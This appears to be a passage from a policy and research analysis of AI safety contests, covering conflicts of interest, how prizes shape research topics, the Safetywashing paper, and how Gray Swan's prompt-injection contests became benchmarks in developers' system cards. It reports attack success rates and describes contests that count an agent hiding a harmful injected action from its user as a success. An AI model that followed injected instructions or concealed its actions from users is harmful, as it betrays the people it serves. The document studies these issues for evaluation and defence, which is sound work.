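Some of these remedies don't transfer to contests. A contest can't give hundreds of strangers the access an employee has. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, which is a job for resident staff, not people competing over a few weeks. A ban on other business with AI companies would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude Gray Swan, and nobody else has a comparable crowd of attackers. It would be more practical to let Gray Swan recruit the crowd and have another body choose the tasks and publish the scores.

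The conflict-of-interest rule in AEF-1 would be easy to apply to public challenges. Before a contest opens, organisers could publish the answers to the six questions, name the people with ties to each company and keep them out of decisions about that company's models. Gray Swan could publish its revenue shares, as Transluce does. A percentage for each large customer might reveal too much about Gray Swan's contracts, but a combined figure for all the companies it ranks would reveal little.

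Money is harder to separate from influence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. Either the fund or the clearinghouse could pay for prizes. Under the first plan, the money would still come largely from the companies, but a company that disliked its ranking couldn't punish one organiser by withdrawing. The fund would need managers whom the companies don't appoint, or the companies could still influence organisers through it.

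Contests could also borrow the right to describe what is missing. A company may have good reason to keep a working attack unpublished, but it has no good safety reason to hide the name of a released model that did badly. Organisers could make developers decide before the contest whether their models will be named, and not let them change that decision after seeing the scores. For unreleased models, the results could at least give the number of variants each company entered, which would address the main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

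An independent body could also recount the results. For Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest, either UK AISI or CAISI could recalculate the published success rates from the full records, check a random sample of the accepted and rejected attacks by hand, and publish the error rates for each company's models without releasing any attacks. Both already have the data, so this would take a few weeks of staff time and no new access agreement, provided the companies didn't object to publication.

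## Which research directions do these events make respectable?

A researcher who picks a subject with a scoreboard, prizes and a guaranteed publication can expect some reward even for a modest idea. In a subject without them, the same researcher may struggle to convince a reviewer that there has been any progress. This very likely affects what people study. It is harder to prove that subjects with contests attract more work than equally important ones without them, and that the contests are the reason.

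Growth in a research direction after a contest doesn't prove that the contest made it respectable. Organisers may pick subjects that are already becoming popular, and a breakthrough can attract both a prize and more researchers.

### What happens to a topic after a prize

The best large-scale evidence comes from science as a whole. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same pace in the ten years before the prize, and measured growth in six ways, including the numbers of papers, citations and newcomers to the topic.

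They expressed the gap *t* years after the prize as

Δₜ = log(*Y*ₜ) − log(*Ỹ*ₜ),

where *Y*ₜ is the figure for the prizewinning topic and *Ỹ*ₜ is the average for its matches. For papers, the gap after ten years was 0.335, which corresponds to about 40% more papers a year. Prizewinning topics also had 33% more citations and 37% more newcomers, and kept 55% more of their existing researchers.

The prize money seems to have mattered little. Citations grew only 1.9% more after prizes that came with money than after prizes without it. Research funding didn't explain the growth either, at least among the 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, where funding stayed flat after the prize.

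Jin and colleagues say their test doesn't establish causation. They matched prizewinning topics with others that had similar pasts, but a prize committee may recognise an important discovery before it affects publication counts. Topics grew most after prizes for recent work, as you would expect if committees were good at spotting topics about to grow quickly. Also, 40% of the prizewinning topics didn't grow more than their matches.

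These were also awards for finished work, such as the Turing Award in computer science. A contest might have a stronger effect, because people have to work on the subject to enter, or a weaker one, because few people outside the field hear who won.

### How machine learning narrowed

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If *xᵢ* is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets and *x̄* is the average use, then

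*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

Koch and colleagues multiplied this coefficient by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. If researchers use one of a task's four datasets 70 times and the other three 10 times each, the corrected coefficient is 0.6, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 in five years. The increase was smaller in research on language.

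Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading face recognition datasets.

This shows concentration but not its cause. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers need to agree on a benchmark before its scores mean much, and that few institutions can afford to build a large one. They suspect that powerful institutions steer research through their datasets, but say proving this was beyond the scope of their study.

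In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use history to argue that AI research concentrated on neural networks partly because of benchmarking. They interviewed 45 people, including former DARPA and NIST officials, and analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. After neural networks won ImageNet in 2012, research on them grew enormously, while work on rival methods stayed about level, so its share of the field shrank. Koch and Peterson write that "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods", a passage quoted in the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025).

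Their own history suggests that a scoreboard may do little to narrow a field until one approach starts winning reliably. Benchmarks had dominated the field since the late 1980s, yet several families of methods flourished under them for more than twenty years. The field narrowed when graphics processors, huge datasets and the budgets of Google and Facebook let deep learning pull ahead. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and people relied even more on benchmarks because the networks were hard to understand.

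### Where the events and the money are

The table sorts the main public events in AI safety since 2022 by subject. The totals are rough, because some organisers didn't announce their prizes and some events fit more than one subject. The table leaves out DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge because it didn't test the safety of AI itself.

| Subject | Events | Known prize money | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
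| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | About 30, including Gray Swan's 19 | About $1.3 million | Mostly software and AI models |
| Trojans | Five, plus the TrojAI rounds | About $100,000 | Mostly software |
| Interpretability | Three | About $1.15 million, including Martian's $1 million offer | Software in the two contests, with ARC judging a fifth of its prize money |
| Evaluation methods | Three | $500,000 offered, about $305,000 paid | Judges for new benchmarks, a formula for forecasts |
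| Deception | One, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge | $500,000, shared with eight other subjects | Seven judges |
| Oversight | One, ARC's prize for eliciting latent knowledge | $274,000 | ARC's researchers |
| Social harms | Four | $900 in cash | People in some, software in others |

Oversight here means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. The social-harm events are the first DEF CON challenge, Singapore's challenge on stereotypes, the face-detection contest and the LLM Privacy Challenge.

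Events are much more concentrated on attacks than the money is. But nearly all the money for interpretability comes from one company, Martian, and without its offer the subject would have about $151,000. Attacks also did well when organisers left the subject open. In SafeBench, for example, two of the three benchmarks that won first prize were about attacks.

Competitions that guarantee a publication currently favour subjects other than attacks. NeurIPS accepted 16 competitions for 2026, of which three are on safety. These concern steering, predicting and explaining models, and none involves attacks, as far as the organisers have said. Five of the others are in physics and engineering, including gravitational waves and nuclear fusion. Prize money is therefore likely to draw researchers towards attacking models, but those who want a paper have some reason to study how models work.

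### Why a quick verdict helps

Most contests last weeks or months and need a decision on every entry. Participants in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest made about 1.8 million attempts. At two minutes each, judging them by hand would have taken 60,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Gray Swan could run the contest only because software could usually check at once whether an agent had, for example, sent an email it shouldn't have.

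Koch and Peterson distinguish formal evaluation, in which everyone accepts one measure, from organic evaluation, in which a field slowly decides what was worthwhile by weighing novelty, rigour, usefulness and other qualities. Formal evaluation gives a funder an answer by a deadline, while organic evaluation can take years. That is too slow for a contest, though a prize for ideas can use a small version of it.

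Deception is hard to score because a false answer isn't necessarily a lie. An organiser would have to know what the model had worked out internally, and finding that out was the unsolved problem in ARC's 2022 contest. Oversight is hard to test realistically because the supervisor must be unable to answer the questions, but the organisers need the answers to keep score. They can recruit non-experts to supervise on questions that only experts can answer, but that is a substitute for the case people worry about, in which no human knows the answer.

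Sponsors have their own reason to like quick verdicts, since a developer can use this month's successful attacks to train its next model.

Rewarding what is easy to count can also encourage the wrong work. An organiser who pays for each successful attack will get plenty of them, but may learn little from most. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times over.

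### From a contest to a system card

The 2025 agent contest shows how a contest's tasks can become an official measure of safety. Gray Swan built the ART benchmark from the contest's successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a plan to update the benchmark regularly with attacks from later contests.

Within months, Anthropic gave the "Gray Swan Agent Red Teaming benchmark" its own section in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a single very strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and that the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

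If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 38% in ten attempts and more than 99% in 100. The lower figure of 63% for 100 attempts suggests that attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, a difference that the single-attempt average doesn't show.

Anthropic included the benchmark again in a system card in early 2026 and gave it a section in the card for Claude Opus 4.8. The headings in both cards call it an "external" benchmark without naming Gray Swan. According to *Gray Swan*, a page of outside notes on Claude Mythos Preview, the version used for that model had 19 scenarios, all on indirect prompt injection, whereas the contest had 44. Gray Swan and Anthropic had also found and corrected errors in the grading. Correcting the errors was better than leaving them in, but it meant that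 Anthropic helped correct a test on which its own model then got the best result.

A later contest seems to have followed the same route. Gray Swan noticed that earlier research on indirect prompt injection largely ignored whether the agent hid the harmful action from its user, so it made concealment a condition of success. It built a benchmark from this contest too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the Claude Opus 5 system card, which includes results from Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. If this is the benchmark from the contest, a definition of success that Gray Swan chose for a $40,000 event now helps determine what a leading developer reports as progress.

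Governments took part in both contests. The UK AI Security Institute works with Gray Swan on the ART benchmark, which came from the earlier contest. CAISI analysed the later one and recommended red-teaming competitions as a way to assess models that already resist known attacks. That recommendation makes it easier for a young researcher to defend prompt injection as a subject, though CAISI had helped with the study it praised.

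This route hasn't become standard across the industry. VentureBeat compared what three developers disclose and listed Gray Swan as an outside tester for only one of them. It also noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had no figures on how defences weaken as an attacker persists. Anthropic's cards still cover subjects other than prompt injection, and the one for Claude Sonnet 5 has sections on child safety, mental health and political bias.

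### Safetywashing

A popular benchmark can also draw people to work that does little for safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary tests of ability didn't. The title refers to presenting improvements in general ability as improvements in safety.

They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capability score is

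Capability*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*.

This number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers called any correlation below 40% low.

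| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
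| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, without doing safety research. Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which cited results on part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison.

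#### How the choice of formula matters

Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, which the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition also uses, combines calibration with accuracy. For a model that is right a share *a* of the time when it states confidence *c*, the score is

(*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 90% confident in each answer and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a much better score, since lower is better. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first part. This would be a serious flaw in a contest meant to find the best-calibrated model, but it isn't one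 in the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, whose organisers want accurate forecasts.

#### Objections to the method

A researcher can use a capability-linked benchmark properly by keeping the model fixed and changing only the safety technique, so that any improvement comes from the technique. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers will keep to it. They say that in earlier research on distorted images, scientists proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later papers gradually stopped using them.

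A high correlation also doesn't make a subject unimportant. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. The paper argues that such problems will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. That advice is sensible if the benchmark captures the whole problem, but TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model knows the facts, so a model that knows them and deceives people anyway could score very well.

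The WMDP result needs care for a different reason. Models score higher on this benchmark the less they know about dangerous subjects, so the weakest models get the best scores. It is still largely a test of ability, but with the ranking reversed. It can't mislead people in the usual way, by making more capable models look safer, but a high score may just mean that a model is bad at biology.

Most of the authors worked at CAIS, and five of them, including Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks, had helped create HarmBench, which did well in the analysis. However, Hendrycks had also helped create ETHICS, which did badly.

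Later contests support the finding on attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between the ability of 13 models and their resistance to indirect prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* points to OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar abilities but differed substantially in how easily attacks broke them. A more capable model evidently isn't automatically more resistant to attack. That may be changing, since OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. But OpenAI was also training its models specifically against attacks, so this doesn't show that greater ability was the cause.

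#### What the analysis implies for contests

These results partly vindicate the organisers of attack contests, because attacks were among the problems that scaling didn't solve. The results look worse for oversight, because the two oversight benchmarks tested mostly measured ability. But Ren and colleagues judged only the available benchmarks, and a subject can be important before anyone has a good way to measure it.

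They go further and call alignment theory, in which researchers reason from imagined future risks to present research problems, "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge came from that kind of reasoning. Funders who followed this advice strictly would give most of their support to subjects with a good test and little to people trying to work out how to test for honesty.

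The paper also left out trojans because they had no well-established benchmark. By then, Mazeika and Hendrycks had helped organise a $50,000 contest on trojans, and Mazeika had helped with a second. A scoreboard and prizes had attracted hundreds of entrants, but the contests had not produced a lasting measure of progress on trojans.

### The case for contests

The strongest defence of benchmarks is how funders chose AI research before them. Koch and Peterson describe how DARPA's managers in the 1970s and 1980s often lacked the expertise to judge the work they were funding, and watched presentations for signs such as "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Grants went mainly to a few famous laboratories, and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum recalled that students of the right professors were "in". A hidden test at least gives unknown researchers a way to show that famous ones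 are wrong.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says of machine-learning benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians had advised keeping test data locked away, but researchers put it online and competed on it for years, and the field still made enormous progress.

Contests in AI safety have also opened the field to outsiders, such as the lawyer who was the best attacker on Gray Swan's original Arena. Koch and colleagues add that shared datasets help poorer universities by letting them use data that a richer institution has paid to collect.

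Organisers may also be following researchers' interests. IARPA was already running detection rounds when the first Trojan Detection Challenge opened in 2022. Prompt injection would probably have become a major subject without prizes, because companies want to sell agents that read email and browse the web, and customers won't trust them if strangers can hijack them. A contest can still improve work on an already popular subject. Gray Swan's 2025 results showed that indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones, which gave developers a specific reason to work on indirect attacks.

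Making a vague problem testable can be a contribution in itself. One way is to replace "Is this agent safe?" with "Will it charge $350 for a $35 vial of insulin?", which has a clear answer. But people may stop asking the vaguer question once they have a score for the specific one.

### What evidence would settle it

NeurIPS could provide the best test of whether contests make a research subject grow or mainly follow existing interest. Its reviewers score each competition proposal, so some proposals must narrowly succeed and others narrowly fail. Researchers could compare the subjects of the two groups over the next five years, counting papers, newcomers and grants. The accepted subjects should grow faster than the rejected ones if contests cause growth, and at about the same rate if they mainly follow interest.

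NeurIPS would have to share its rejected proposals in confidence. It accepts fewer than 20 a year, only a handful of them on safety, so the result would apply more to machine learning in general than to safety. Someone could enlarge the sample by applying Jin and colleagues' matching method to contests at other conferences.

Researchers could also track people instead of subjects. Gray Swan and Kaggle know who entered their contests and where they finished. Someone who just missed a prize is probably about as able as someone who just won one. If those who just won were much more likely than those who just missed to be working on AI safety three years later, the prize itself would be part of the reason. This comparison wouldn't measure the effect of holding the contest, since both groups had entered it.

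Neither comparison would show whether a contest had drawn people away from more valuable work. A thousand new papers on prompt injection are a clear gain if their authors would otherwise have worked on advertising, but may be a loss if they would have worked on oversight. To find out, researchers would need to check what entrants published before the contest and ask them what work they gave up to take part.
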